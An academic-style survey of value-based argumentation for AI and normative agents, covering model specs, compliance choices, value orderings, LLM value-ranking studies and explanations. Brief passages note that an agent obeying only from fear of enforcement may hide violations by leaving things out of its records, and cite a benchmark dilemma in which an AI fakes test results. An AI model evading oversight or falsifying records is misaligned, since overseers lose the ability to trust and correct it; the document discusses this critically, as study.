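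OpenAI's revised Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.

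OpenAI gives its models less freedom than Bench-Capon and Modgil would give their agents. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI said it did not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, and that they should follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. The objection about authority would then apply to the designer instead of the agent.

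The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also combines firm limits with judgment. It absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and Claude is supposed to respect these limits even when presented with a persuasive argument for an exception. For most other matters, Anthropic prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation, though it acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate.

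Training a model to respect these firm boundaries makes violations less likely, but it is not regimentation in the strict sense, which makes a violation impossible by deleting a step from the transition system. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

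Written guidance also has to show a model what good judgment looks like in hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples resemble the blocked lane with no oncoming traffic, where changing lane is the best choice whether safety or progress ranks higher. A model could get all of them right without learning what to do when safety and progress conflict, as they do when another car is coming.

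## Compliance decisions by companies and under the law

The gatekeeper and the driver each have a few seconds to decide about a rule whose wording is fairly clear. A company usually has more time, but it often has to work out for itself how to obey a regulation and then defend its answer to an authority. In *Norm Emergence in Regulatory Compliance*, Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2014) call such regulations open norms and compare them to a recipe that calls for salt "according to taste", where the right amount depends on the dish and the guests.

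### Choosing security measures

Under European customs rules, for example, a company that trades across borders can apply to become an authorised economic operator, which brings less supervision and paperwork. Dutch Customs' *AEO self-assessment* tells applicants that the standards are open, so the company has to identify its own risks and decide which measures to take before it applies. This also helps customs authorities. The European Commission's *AEO Compact Model* (2016) explains that they want to aim their checks at risks instead of picking declarations at random, and that they take account of the measures companies have already taken.

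In *Value-based argumentation for justifying compliance*, Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2011) apply the argument scheme for choosing an action to compliance decisions. The action is a control measure. A control objective, which is a norm the company has adopted, takes the place of the goal. Corporate values motivate the choice of measure.

Suppose an exporter has to keep strangers away from its loaded containers. It could hire guards, or put up a fence and give its staff electronic badges. The badges are cheaper, but they record where employees go all day. If both measures would keep strangers out, the exporter hires guards if it ranks privacy above cost and otherwise chooses the fence and badges.

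Values have a narrower role here than in the park example, where they can justify setting the norm aside. The exporter has already adopted the norm as its goal, so its values only help it choose how to meet the norm, and ranking cost first doesn't justify leaving the yard unsecured. In practice, the difference between choosing how to meet the norm and setting it aside is less clear, because an open norm doesn't state how secure a yard must be. A company that cares mostly about cost will probably settle for less security and treat it as sufficient.

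A footnote in *Value-based argumentation for justifying compliance* points out that the 2006 version of the scheme does not formally connect goals to values, but connects each only to actions. A model of the exporter could therefore record that guards promote security without recording that security is the reason for keeping strangers out. The rules that Atkinson and Bench-Capon added in 2016 would fill this gap by linking goals to values directly.

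### The audit dialogue

The exporter must then convince the regulator that it has worked out which regulations matter to its business, that it had good reasons for its measures, and that the measures work. Burgemeestre and colleagues formalise this conversation as an audit dialogue and illustrate it with safety and security measures that a company took under EU customs regulation.

An auditor might use the critical questions from the argument scheme to challenge the exporter. One factual question is whether the badge readers work. If they are broken, the exporter's argument fails whatever its values are. Whether guards would have been better is partly a matter of preference, so an auditor who would have chosen guards has little reason to object if the badges achieve the objective.

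*The Role of Trust in Government Control of Businesses*, by Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2010), describes how these conversations came about in the Netherlands. The tax and customs administration used to demand documents for every shipment, inspect the goods, and punish violations up to seven years old. Under its newer approach, companies interpret the legislation, set up their own controls and supply the evidence. If officials notice something odd, they talk to the company before considering a sanction. Deliberate fraud still brings severe penalties.

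The new approach requires officials to trust the company, and the 2010 paper uses a theory that divides trust into three stages. In calculus-based trust, each side keeps comparing the rewards of behaving well with the punishment for behaving badly. In knowledge-based trust, each understands the other's norms, motives and plans well enough to predict what it will do. In identification-based trust, they share each other's aims so fully that one could act for the other. Burgemeestre and colleagues find that the Dutch approach corresponds to knowledge-based trust, although officials still collect the information that calculus-based trust requires, such as the number of past violations. They doubt that a regulator could ever rely on shared aims alone, because a government has to justify its decisions with data, such as an exporter's entry logs.

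These findings are based on documents, including those on the certification of a petrochemical company, and on interviews with ten experts from the tax and customs administration. They are better evidence of how regulators see the relationship than of how companies see it.

Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan later added a way to diagram the arguments and taught the method to people who work with EU customs regulations (*Value-based argumentation for designing and auditing security measures*, 2013). The practitioners generally found it helpful, particularly for bringing out unstated motives. However, they learned it on a simplified example, and their approval doesn't show that their audits improved.

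In *Agent Architectures for Compliance*, the same researchers, Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan (2009), also apply their ideas to software. They argue that different kinds of norm require different abilities in an agent. A norm that states a principle requires the agent to be able to reflect on the consequences of its actions. An agent with only a list of forbidden actions could enforce "no entry without a badge", but it could not work out how to follow "keep the yard secure".

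### Checking an act and choosing one

An audit mixes compliance checking with compliance choice, which *Beyond the Digital Judge* (Ceci and Bianculli, 2025) aims to keep separate. In compliance checking, a judge or an internal compliance officer decides after an act whether somebody broke a norm. A compliance choice is an agent's decision, before acting, about whether to obey.

Someone who checks compliance works with past facts. A court may not be sure what happened, but the burden of proof determines what it should treat as true. Outside criminal trials, it often doesn't need to ask why someone acted, so it can find that a company broke a rule without deciding whether the company made a mistake, misread the law, took a risk or broke the rule on purpose. But someone deciding whether to comply doesn't yet know how things will turn out, and has to consider what they want as well as what the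 law says.

Ceci and Bianculli complain that research on representing legal reasoning deals only with checking compliance, so we have models of a digital judge but not of a digital agent. This fairly describes most compliance software, which is built on the assumption that agents will obey every rule that applies to them. It is a little too strong as a claim about all the research, because Bench-Capon and Modgil's driver makes a compliance choice, and so does the exporter when it picks its measures.

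Three factors influence a compliance choice in their account, which takes them from Verheij's work on ethical decisions:

- **Law** includes statutes, case law and official guidelines.
- **Context** is the situation the agent is in.
- **Values** are the agent's own, in its order of importance.

The factors also combine in pairs. Law and values give legal principles, values and context give the agent's goals, and law and context give enforcement, meaning the chance that somebody will catch and punish the agent in this situation.

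### The price of a bus ticket

Enforcement is the easiest of these to calculate. Ceci and Bianculli use the example of a passenger who is thinking of riding a bus without a ticket. If the fine is 10 euros and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is

0.1 × 10 = 1 euro

so riding without a ticket pays whenever a ticket costs more than 1 euro. Companies make similar calculations under the name of risk management.

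The calculation assumes that the fine is the only bad consequence of being caught. That may be roughly true for one bus ride, but less so for a habit. After 20 rides, the passenger has an 88% chance of having been caught at least once. If being caught even once leads to a criminal record, or makes an exporter lose its customs status, the agent has to add that loss to the fine.

The sum also leaves out everything the passenger might care about besides money. Someone who feels as bad about cheating as about losing 2 euros will buy a ticket at any price up to 3 euros, and someone who ranks honesty strictly above money will buy one at any price. The sum leaves out other people too, such as the passengers whose fares pay for the bus.

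Ceci and Bianculli agree that greed is not the only reason for breaking a norm. Sometimes an agent can't avoid breaking one, because two rules or two countries' laws conflict. A violation can also improve safety or working conditions, and they cite a review of research on industrial safety in which a quarter of the papers described violations as positive. These cases support the argument that rules must sometimes be broken, but an agent that only compares fares with fines would not recognise such cases.

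### The doctor and the cryptocurrency firm

Ceci and Bianculli work through two cases based on real events, with the names removed.

In one case, a doctor helps consenting patients die in a country where this is a crime unless the sole purpose is to relieve pain. Prosecutors take him to trial several times over deaths in which he gave no lethal injection, and he is acquitted. He then gives a patient a lethal injection and publicly confesses, more or less asking to be prosecuted, because he wants a court to declare such acts lawful. This time the court convicts him of second-degree murder.

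In the other case, a cryptocurrency firm knowingly handles transactions for sanctioned groups, such as hackers who extort ransoms. The anti-money-laundering authority eventually fines the firm heavily.

| | The doctor | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To end suffering, and to make a public statement | More clients and more profit |
| Values in favour | Benevolence, the patient's freedom, achievement | Power through resources |
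| Values against | Social security, his own freedom | Social security, obedience to norms, reputation |
| Role of enforcement risk | Little or none, since he wanted a trial | Probably large |
| Does the purpose matter in court? | Yes, because the exception depends on it | Hardly at all |

The firm's reasoning resembles the passenger's. Suppose it expected to earn 30 million euros from these clients and thought it had a one-in-five chance of a 100-million-euro fine. The expected fine is 20 million euros, so the firm goes ahead, and when it is fined, it considers itself unlucky. Its calculation leaves out the people who paid the ransoms. A higher fine or stricter supervision could change the firm's choice without changing what it cares about.

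Neither would have had much effect on the doctor. Before he acted, his main reason against acting was that he might go to prison. His reasons in favour were that he could help his patients and make a statement, perhaps gaining some renown. He ranked both above staying out of prison.

### Reasons for acting and reasons given in court

In court, the defence argued that causing death to remove pain is not murder, and the opposing argument was that causing death is always murder. Ceci and Bianculli resolve this conflict by ranking personal freedom against social security. Neither the doctor's wish to make a statement nor the risk of prison is part of this conflict, so a program that learned about doctors' decisions only from legal arguments would miss both.

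Ceci and Bianculli point out that, oddly, personal freedom in this example counts against assisting the patient before the act but in the doctor's favour in court. They take this as a reason to model both stages carefully. A simpler explanation is that they have used one name for two values. The doctor risks his own freedom, while the defence relies on the patient's. The models of the Ultimatum Game avoid this by recording each player's money separately. If the designer separates freedom in the same way, the patient's freedom supports the act at both stages, and the doctor's is a reason against it only beforehand.

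The verdicts also changed, although the statute apparently did not. Ceci and Bianculli connect the conviction to two differences between the trials: the doctor had given the injection himself, and he had aired controversial views about life and religion while confessing. They conclude that a court's reading of the law is linked to the goals and values of the person on trial. Since both differences arose in the same trial, the injection alone may explain the conviction.

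### Fitting the law to the act

Many people who break a norm do not think they are breaking it. They accept the law's authority but read it as not covering their own act. Ceci and Bianculli argue that a judge is supposed to choose the reading that best fits the principles behind the law, while an agent often decides what to do first and then looks for a reading that allows it. In court, defendants are expected to offer whichever reading makes the act lawful, or as close to lawful as possible, even if they don't believe it.

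In an argumentation framework, the procedure would start with the agent's ordering of values, which determines its action. The program would then check whether some interpretation of the norm, under the same ordering, makes that action lawful. It would find one for the doctor, because a person who puts freedom first can read the exception for pain relief broadly.

It is reasonable to ask whether a rule has a reading that makes an act lawful. Legal systems contain general principles that limit what specific rules can require, and people who rely on such a principle may be right. But finding a convenient reading is poor evidence that the act is lawful. Suppose each possible reading of a vague rule has a one-in-ten chance of allowing the act, independently of the others. Few people would try 30 readings, but a computer easily could, and it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that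 allows the act.

One safeguard is to ask whether the agent would accept the same reading of a rule if that reading worked against it. If the cryptocurrency firm reads the sanctions as covering only named people and not the companies they own, it should also accept that reading from a rival that handles money stolen from the firm.

### Should an artificial agent reason this way?

Ceci and Bianculli think that artificial agents should weigh values and legal restrictions in each situation as a human would. They want researchers to represent human legal reasoning "as it is, and not as we would like it to be". They argue that a model of the justifications people give in court would be a poor guide to action, because those justifications are often not why people acted. They also argue that a system that cannot determine why somebody broke a law will treat the doctor and the firm alike. Finally,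 they worry that if people learn from automated systems that compliance means applying rules blindly, they may stop asking what the rules are for, which Ceci and Bianculli consider especially dangerous while democracy is in decline around the world.

These are good reasons to model how people make compliance choices. A regulator needs such a model to predict what a firm will do, and a court might use one to tell a mistake from a deliberate risk. They are weaker reasons to build agents that choose in the same way, because the firm's reasoning has the same human flaws as the doctor's. An agent that imitated people would also learn to interpret the law to suit its wishes.

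Enforcement risk is the most worrying part to copy. An agent that obeys because it might be caught also has a reason to avoid detection, for example by leaving things out of its records. The lower the risk, the more violations become worthwhile. A designer could prevent this by having the agent reason as if the authorities were certain to find out. The bus passenger would then ride without a ticket only if the ticket cost more than 10 euros. The doctor, who confessed in public, would make the same choice as before. The firm would face a sure loss of 70 million euros and turn the clients away. This removes the incentive to hide, but it doesn't make an agent good, since the firm would still accept the clients if they brought in more than the fine.

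The designer could also separate the values the agent uses to interpret the law from those it uses to choose an action. The agent would first interpret the law according to its purposes, as a judge should, and only then consider what it or its owner wants. If it still found a strong reason to break the norm, it would have to describe the act as a violation. People could then argue about whether the violation was justified, which is harder if the agent has already redefined it as compliance. The agent would keep the ability to see the point of a rule, which is what Ceci and Bianculli want most. This separation would also make it easier to compare the agent's stated reasons with its actual ones.

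### When the law itself requires weighing

Finding out what the law requires is harder to separate from weighing values when the legal test is itself a comparison of values. In international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, the principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander therefore has to weigh these values to find out what the rule requires.

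An ordering of values can't express this test. If protecting civilians always ranked above military advantage, the law would forbid every attack expected to harm even one civilian. If military advantage always ranked higher, no amount of civilian harm would be excessive. Amounts matter, as they did when a small gain in safety outweighed two large losses, but the law provides no rate for exchanging one value for the other.

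Researchers have nevertheless tried to model the proportionality test. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announces a weighting model by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers for systems that support military decisions. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers propose a broader framework for building humanitarian law into military AI. They base it on the series of assessments that commanders already make before using force, so that it reflects both the law and military practice.

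According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), Taylor Woodcock, one of the researchers behind the weighting model, concluded that the systems of the time could not make the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too much on computational models may displace people's own judgment and make civilian harm seem normal. Better systems would not remove this danger and might increase it, because people have more reason to stop checking a system that is usually right.

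Here too, people are strongly tempted to apply the law so that it permits what they already want to do. A commander who wants to attack, for example, can make the harm seem proportionate by raising the estimate of the military advantage. A program that records the estimates and weights before anyone sees the verdict would make this easier to detect, but it would not show that the weights were right. A badly chosen weight would affect every decision the program supports.

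## Whose ordering of values, and how it is obtained

An ordering of values can be wrong, just as a weight can, and reasoning with it will not reveal the mistake, because the method shows only what follows from the ordering. A gatekeeper that ranks quiet above life will keep an ambulance out, and every step of its argument will be valid. A designer therefore needs a way to recognise an unacceptable ordering and a source for an acceptable one.

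### A test for selfishness

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, propose a test that depends on whose values the agent puts first. They return to Hal, the diabetic who takes Carla's insulin, and record two values separately for each person. One is life. The other is freedom, which a person loses by running out of money. They assume that nobody ranks a person's freedom above that same person's life, and compare five orderings that Hal might hold:

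| Ordering | Hal's ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Morally correct | Both lives equally, then both people's freedom equally |
| Self-interested | His life, her life, his freedom, her freedom |
| Selfish | His life, his freedom, her life, her freedom |
| Noble | Her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom |
| Sacrificial | Her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom |

Only the selfish ordering fails the test, because it puts Hal's freedom, a lesser value, above Carla's life, a greater one. An action justified only by this ordering may be prudent but isn't morally permissible. Hal may still put his own life before Carla's, since the two values are equally important.

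The morally correct ordering treats people equally because, before the accident, nobody knows who will lose their insulin. If this ordering settles what to do, the agent is obliged to do it. Otherwise the agent may follow any other ordering except the selfish one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an action excusable if it follows the self-interested ordering, praiseworthy if it follows the noble one, and beyond the call of duty if it follows the sacrificial one.

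Hal knows whether he has money himself, but he doesn't know whether Carla could afford to replace her insulin:

| Who has money | What equal treatment requires | What Hal should do, given what he knows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Take the insulin; paying is optional | Take it and pay |
| Only Hal | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |
| Only Carla | Take it | Taking it is at least excusable |
| Neither | Leave it | Taking it is at least excusable |

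Hal has to pay if he has money. Refusing would be acceptable if Carla also had money, but if she had none, he could defend refusing only by ranking his money above her life.

The choice is hard when neither has money, because one of them will die whatever Hal does. Under equal treatment, he should leave the insulin, but he can't tell this case from the one in which Carla could easily buy more. Only a sacrificial Hal would leave the insulin in both cases, and Carla would have to be selfish to expect that of him. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that if Carla turns out to have no money, taking the insulin is excusable but not morally correct.

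This conclusion depends on their model letting the argument for leaving the insulin attack the argument for taking it, but not the other way round. If the two lives are valued equally, the argument for taking it is therefore defeated. Since Hal cannot both take the insulin and leave it, the arguments could just as well attack each other, and valuing the lives equally would then leave the choice open. That would also fit better with their view that a lawmaker should be indifferent about who survives. The excuse also depends on Hal's ignorance, so he would lose it if he knew that Carla had no money.

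The test is useful for ruling out orderings, but it depends on people already agreeing on which values are greater. A designer can't use it to decide whether privacy matters more than progress. Like orderings themselves, it also ignores amounts, so on a strict reading anyone who puts others at a tiny risk by driving to the beach is acting selfishly. It also ignores how many people are affected, so it allows Hal to rank his own life first even if two strangers will die as a result.

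### When morality leaves a choice open

When both Hal and Carla have money, the morally correct ordering gives two preferred extensions. Hal takes the insulin in both, but in one he pays for it and in the other Carla replaces it herself. Morality determines only a partial order here, with either person's life above either person's money but no ranking between his money and hers.

An agent in this position can start by looking for an action that every extension supports, here taking the insulin. It can settle the rest by adding any preference that the moral order allows. Hal keeps his money if he is self-interested and pays if he is noble. An artificial agent usually acts for somebody, so it could ask that person for a preference or follow one they stated earlier.

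Lawmakers could also settle the matter for everyone. If the law forbade taking insulin without paying, Hal would die if he had no money, even when Carla could easily replace the insulin. A law that permits taking it but requires payment from anyone who can afford it leads to a good outcome in all four situations, although it favours people in Carla's position when both have money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would prefer to permit payment without requiring it, provided that lawmakers can trust people not to be selfish. If they can't, favouring Carla may be justified. An agent's designer has a similar choice between fixing every priority and leaving some to the user.

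How much an ordering matters also depends on what other agents do. In a simulation that Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe, the state gives insulin to anyone who runs out. Carla then never buys her own insulin, and because her life is no longer in danger, Hal pays her only if he is noble or sacrificial. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest adding a value for the stigma of being fined, which could lead even a selfish Hal to pay.

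### Learning an ordering from cases and stories

Courts rank values publicly and with authority. If a court excuses Hal, and life and property are the only values at stake, the court has ranked life above property. In 2005, Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon automated the inference of such rankings from decisions with a program called AGATHA. It forms a theory to explain a set of past decisions, then revises the theory to explain more of them until it finds no further improvement. AGATHA attributes the best theory's ordering of values to the courts.

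Somebody first has to describe the cases in terms of the values at stake, and the cases have to contain enough conflicts between those values to determine their order. Suppose courts have ranked life above property and life above privacy, but have never had to choose between property and privacy. Two of the six possible orderings then fit the decisions equally well. A complete ordering of ten values requires at least nine comparisons, and courts may never have to choose between most pairs of values.

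The decisions may also be bad or out of date. A program that learned from Victorian courts, which transported people for stealing food, would probably rank property far too high. In *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case, Justice Marshall accepted that precedent has to give way when values change. Even so, Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer this source to data mining, which finds the rules that most cases support. A single decision by a high court can establish an exception that a statistical method would treat as noise.

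Stories can be used in much the same way. Floris Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon developed a method of inferring motives from choices, originally for people involved in legal cases. If a character gives up one value to promote another, the choice shows how the character ranks them, and the ending usually shows whether the storyteller approves. Fables and parables suit this method because they involve few values and their lessons are obvious. But the fable of the ant teaches that justice matters more than mercy, and the parable of the Prodigal Son teaches the opposite, so the ordering depends largely on who selects the stories. Stories with obvious lessons also give little guidance on close decisions.

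Another method infers the ordering of values from the arguments that people accept. In 2007, Bench-Capon, Sylvie Doutre and Paul Dunne devised a dialogue game that takes a value-based argumentation framework and a set of arguments, and finds the audiences, if any, that would accept the whole set. The result can be a partial order, because several audiences may accept the same arguments.

The four arguments about Hal show how this can go wrong. Suppose someone thinks, as Coleman did, that Hal was justified but has to pay compensation. Only an audience that ranks property above life accepts the argument about compensation, so the procedure will assign that ordering to them. They would probably deny it, because they want Hal to save his life first and pay afterwards. The framework cannot represent this view, so it explains their verdict by an ordering they don't hold. If the procedure finds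 no ordering, either their verdicts are inconsistent or the framework lacks an argument or a value that they rely on.

### Asking designers and users

The simplest way to get an ordering is to ask someone for it. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, suggest that who sets the ordering should depend on how much harm the system could do. Users could be free to order the values of a smart home, because a malfunction there can't kill hundreds of people. For more critical systems, they expect the authorities that approve a product for sale to specify the relevant values and priorities.

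People may find it hard to state an ordering they would follow in practice. A user may also choose an ordering that benefits them at other people's expense, though the test for selfishness would partly detect this. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that giving all agents a designer's ordering imposes the designer's view of morality on everyone, and some diversity between agents may be useful.

### The smart home and the police

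An agent usually affects several people who want different things from it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* proposes a "moral council" for such an agent. Each stakeholder supplies norms and the values behind them, and a program turns these into arguments.

In the main example, a smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It has five arguments to consider:

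- **Parents:** This is bad behaviour, so alert us and leave the police out of it. (Health, responsibility, autonomy)
- **Manufacturer:** Don't report customers to the police unless the law requires it. (Good to consumers, privacy)
- **Law:** A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so alert the police. (Health, legality)
- **Teenager:** If the marijuana is for medical use, smoking it doesn't count as illegal.
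- **Sensors:** The marijuana is for recreational use.

The argument from the sensors defeats the teenager's. The law's argument conflicts with the parents' and the manufacturer's. This leaves two preferred extensions, one for alerting the police and one against. The program chooses between the extensions by comparing the sets of values behind them. It ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health.

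If the home compares the sets by their highest values (the democratic way), it alerts the police, because legality ranks above every value in the other set. If it compares them by their lowest values (the elitist way), the sets tie, because both include health.

Liao and colleagues say they don't want the law always to come first. But when legality tops the ordering, the democratic way favours whichever side alone can cite it, however many other values the other side has. Swapping legality and responsibility would keep the police out of the house. The decision therefore depends on how these two values are ranked, and Liao and colleagues assume that ranking. They leave the choice of ordering and fairness between stakeholders as challenges for future research. Someone who submits their norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an advantage.

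In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) avoid a fixed ordering of stakeholders or values because people may never agree on one. Their program first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments together settle the matter. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms to form new arguments. As a last resort, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

Combining norms can produce an argument that no stakeholder could have made alone. In an example about a smart speaker, the manufacturer supplies the norm that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally. The law supplies the norm that a company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the European data protection regulation. Together, these imply that a manufacturer registered in Norway must comply with the regulation. This conclusion is an argument against another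 of the manufacturer's norms, that the speaker should collect data without the user's permission if it detects a serious danger.

This could settle some disputes without ranking anybody. For the others, somebody still has to write the priority rules, and that person decides whose values win. The stakeholders also have to anticipate the sensitive situations, because the agent may have to reason in real time and so can't consult them, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out in its discussion of Jiminy.

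### The sprinkler in the rain

Even an ordering that everyone accepts may not suit every situation. In CAVA, the framework with the garden sprinkler, McKinlay and colleagues let the context change the model. Each context has a condition, such as rain, and a list of things to add to or remove from the model while the condition holds. If two contexts conflict, the more specific one overrides the other.

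By default, functioning ranks above conservation in the model, so the sprinkler turns on. When it rains, the garden will be watered whether or not the sprinkler runs, and neither value ranks above the other. Turning on is still acceptable for the sake of functioning, but staying off now serves functioning equally well and also saves water, so the sprinkler stays off.

This may not be a change of priorities. A gardener who always puts the plants first would also turn the sprinkler off in the rain, because running it does nothing for the plants. An agent that used its second value to break ties would do the same without changing its ordering. CAVA has to drop the ranking because otherwise the argument for watering would still defeat the argument for saving water, and the two options would tie. A drought would be a better example, because the garden would need the sprinkler even more, but a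 town short of drinking water might reasonably put conservation first.

An agent is harder to predict if its priorities can change. The designer also has to write each context in advance and resolve conflicts between them. Suppose one context puts conservation first during a drought and another puts functioning first when the lawn is newly planted. Neither is more specific than the other, so CAVA can't combine them unless the designer adds a third context for a new lawn in a drought. McKinlay and colleagues have not yet implemented the framework in software.

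### Do language models have an ordering?

Language models already choose between values when they answer questions. A designer could use a model's own priorities as an audience only if the model ordered values the same way from one question to the next.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, looked for such orderings in more than 20 models. They used 3,000 dilemmas in which one or more of 16 values support each of two possible actions. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but reporting it would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Each choice a model makes counts as a win for the values that support it, and the wins determine a rating for each value, as game results determine a chess player's rating.

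They also asked two of the models directly which values mattered more. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking based on choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. A designer who asked either model for its ordering would therefore get one that doesn't match its choices.

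The choices were more consistent than the answers, and giving a model more time to reason made little difference. But the rankings depended on who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems. Such ratings produce a ranking from any set of wins and losses, even a circular one, so the ranking doesn't show that an ordering guided the individual choices.

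Models from different developers also have different priorities. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated over 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two values, and scored the answers of twelve models from 0 to 6 for how strongly they favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. The values they tended to favour were ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok. The five OpenAI models often disagreed with each other although they share the same published guidance, which suggests that the guidance leaves many priorities open. The alignmentforum.org post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* used the same data to rank each model's values, and found that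 the rankings predicted behaviour on other questions only some of the time.

Context can change a model's priorities a great deal. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put 1,440 questions about conflicts between Schwartz's ten values to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered neutrally, as someone who favoured a value, and as someone who opposed it. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, both roles shifted the answers in the expected direction. When the questions demanded an immediate choice under high stakes, all ten models gave security a higher priority and pleasure a lower one. Some priorities were harder to shift, and all ten models avoided a negative view of self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and nature) even when asked to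 criticise them.

A role or an emergency might be a good reason to change priorities, but the order of presentation is not. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models ranked moral principles consistently. Changing only the order of presentation changed the results in 26 of 30 sets. The most stable model, GPT-5.2, had the same results in only three of six sets.

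A model's decisions seem to be more stable than the value rankings that researchers infer from them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording a clinical case changed fewer than 9% of three models' decisions on average, while repeating it word for word changed 3%. The rankings of individual values were more sensitive to rewording. A model can therefore be fairly reliable on a familiar kind of case without having an ordering of values that a designer could extract and use for other kinds of cases.

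On this evidence, the models' own rankings are not stable enough to serve as an audience. A designer could put an ordering in the instructions instead. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told two models to treat a particular value as supreme, that value rose to first place in all 20 tests, but they did not test whether a model can follow a complete ordering. The instruction worked even for power, which the two models otherwise ranked ninth and tenth, so anyone who can rewrite the instructions can replace the ordering. It would be safer to keep the ordering in a separate argumentation framework, where people can inspect it, and use the model only to suggest arguments.

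## Explaining an agent's choice by its values

If people can inspect an agent's ranking of values, the agent can also cite that ranking when they ask why it acted. A value-based explanation consists of the argument for the action, the objections to it, and the ranking that decided between them.

### Why this and not that?

Suppose an agent at a bank checks outgoing payments. A customer wants to send £4,000 to an account opened yesterday, which may be a sign of fraud. The agent can pay at once, hold the payment until the customer confirms it by phone, or refuse it. It ranks the customer's autonomy first, the security of the customer's savings second and promptness third.

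| Action | Argument for it | Strongest objection | Does the objection succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | Promptness | The customer may lose the money (security) | Yes |
| Hold | Security | The money will arrive late (promptness) | No |
| Refuse | Security | The customer no longer decides (autonomy) | Yes |

The agent holds the payment. A full explanation would cover the whole table, but a customer who asks why usually has one alternative in mind. If the customer asks "Why did you hold it instead of paying it?", the agent can answer that the new account may be fraudulent and that it ranks security above promptness. If it ranked promptness above security, it would have paid. This explanation shows the customer that they can dispute either the risk of fraud or the ranking.

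The answer to "Why hold it and not refuse it?" is that both actions protect the savings, but refusing takes the decision away from the customer. Changing how the agent ranks its values would not be enough to make refusal the only acceptable action. If security ranked above autonomy, the objection to refusing would fail, but security also supports holding, so the agent could do either. To settle on refusal, it would also need a new fact, such as that the fraudster has the customer's phone.

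*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) answers questions of the form "why X rather than Y?" for belief-desire-intention agents. The method uses a record of what the agent did, together with the events that trigger its plans and the conditions under which it may use them. These conditions are enough to explain the choice if Y was impossible at the time, but if the agent could have done either, the explanation also needs a preference.

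### The robot and the refused medicine

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) shows how to compute such explanations for a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot has ten true-or-false perceptions, six possible actions and seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The duties serve as values, but the robot doesn't rank them in a fixed order.

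In their example, it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. A decision tree turns these perceptions into a score for each action on each duty. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The table omits the two duties concerning interaction and immobility because they score 0 throughout.

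| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn that an overseer will hear of the refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

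The robot compares actions using a principle that a learning program derived from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. The principle has ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference between two actions' scores on every duty. One action is preferable to another if their score differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

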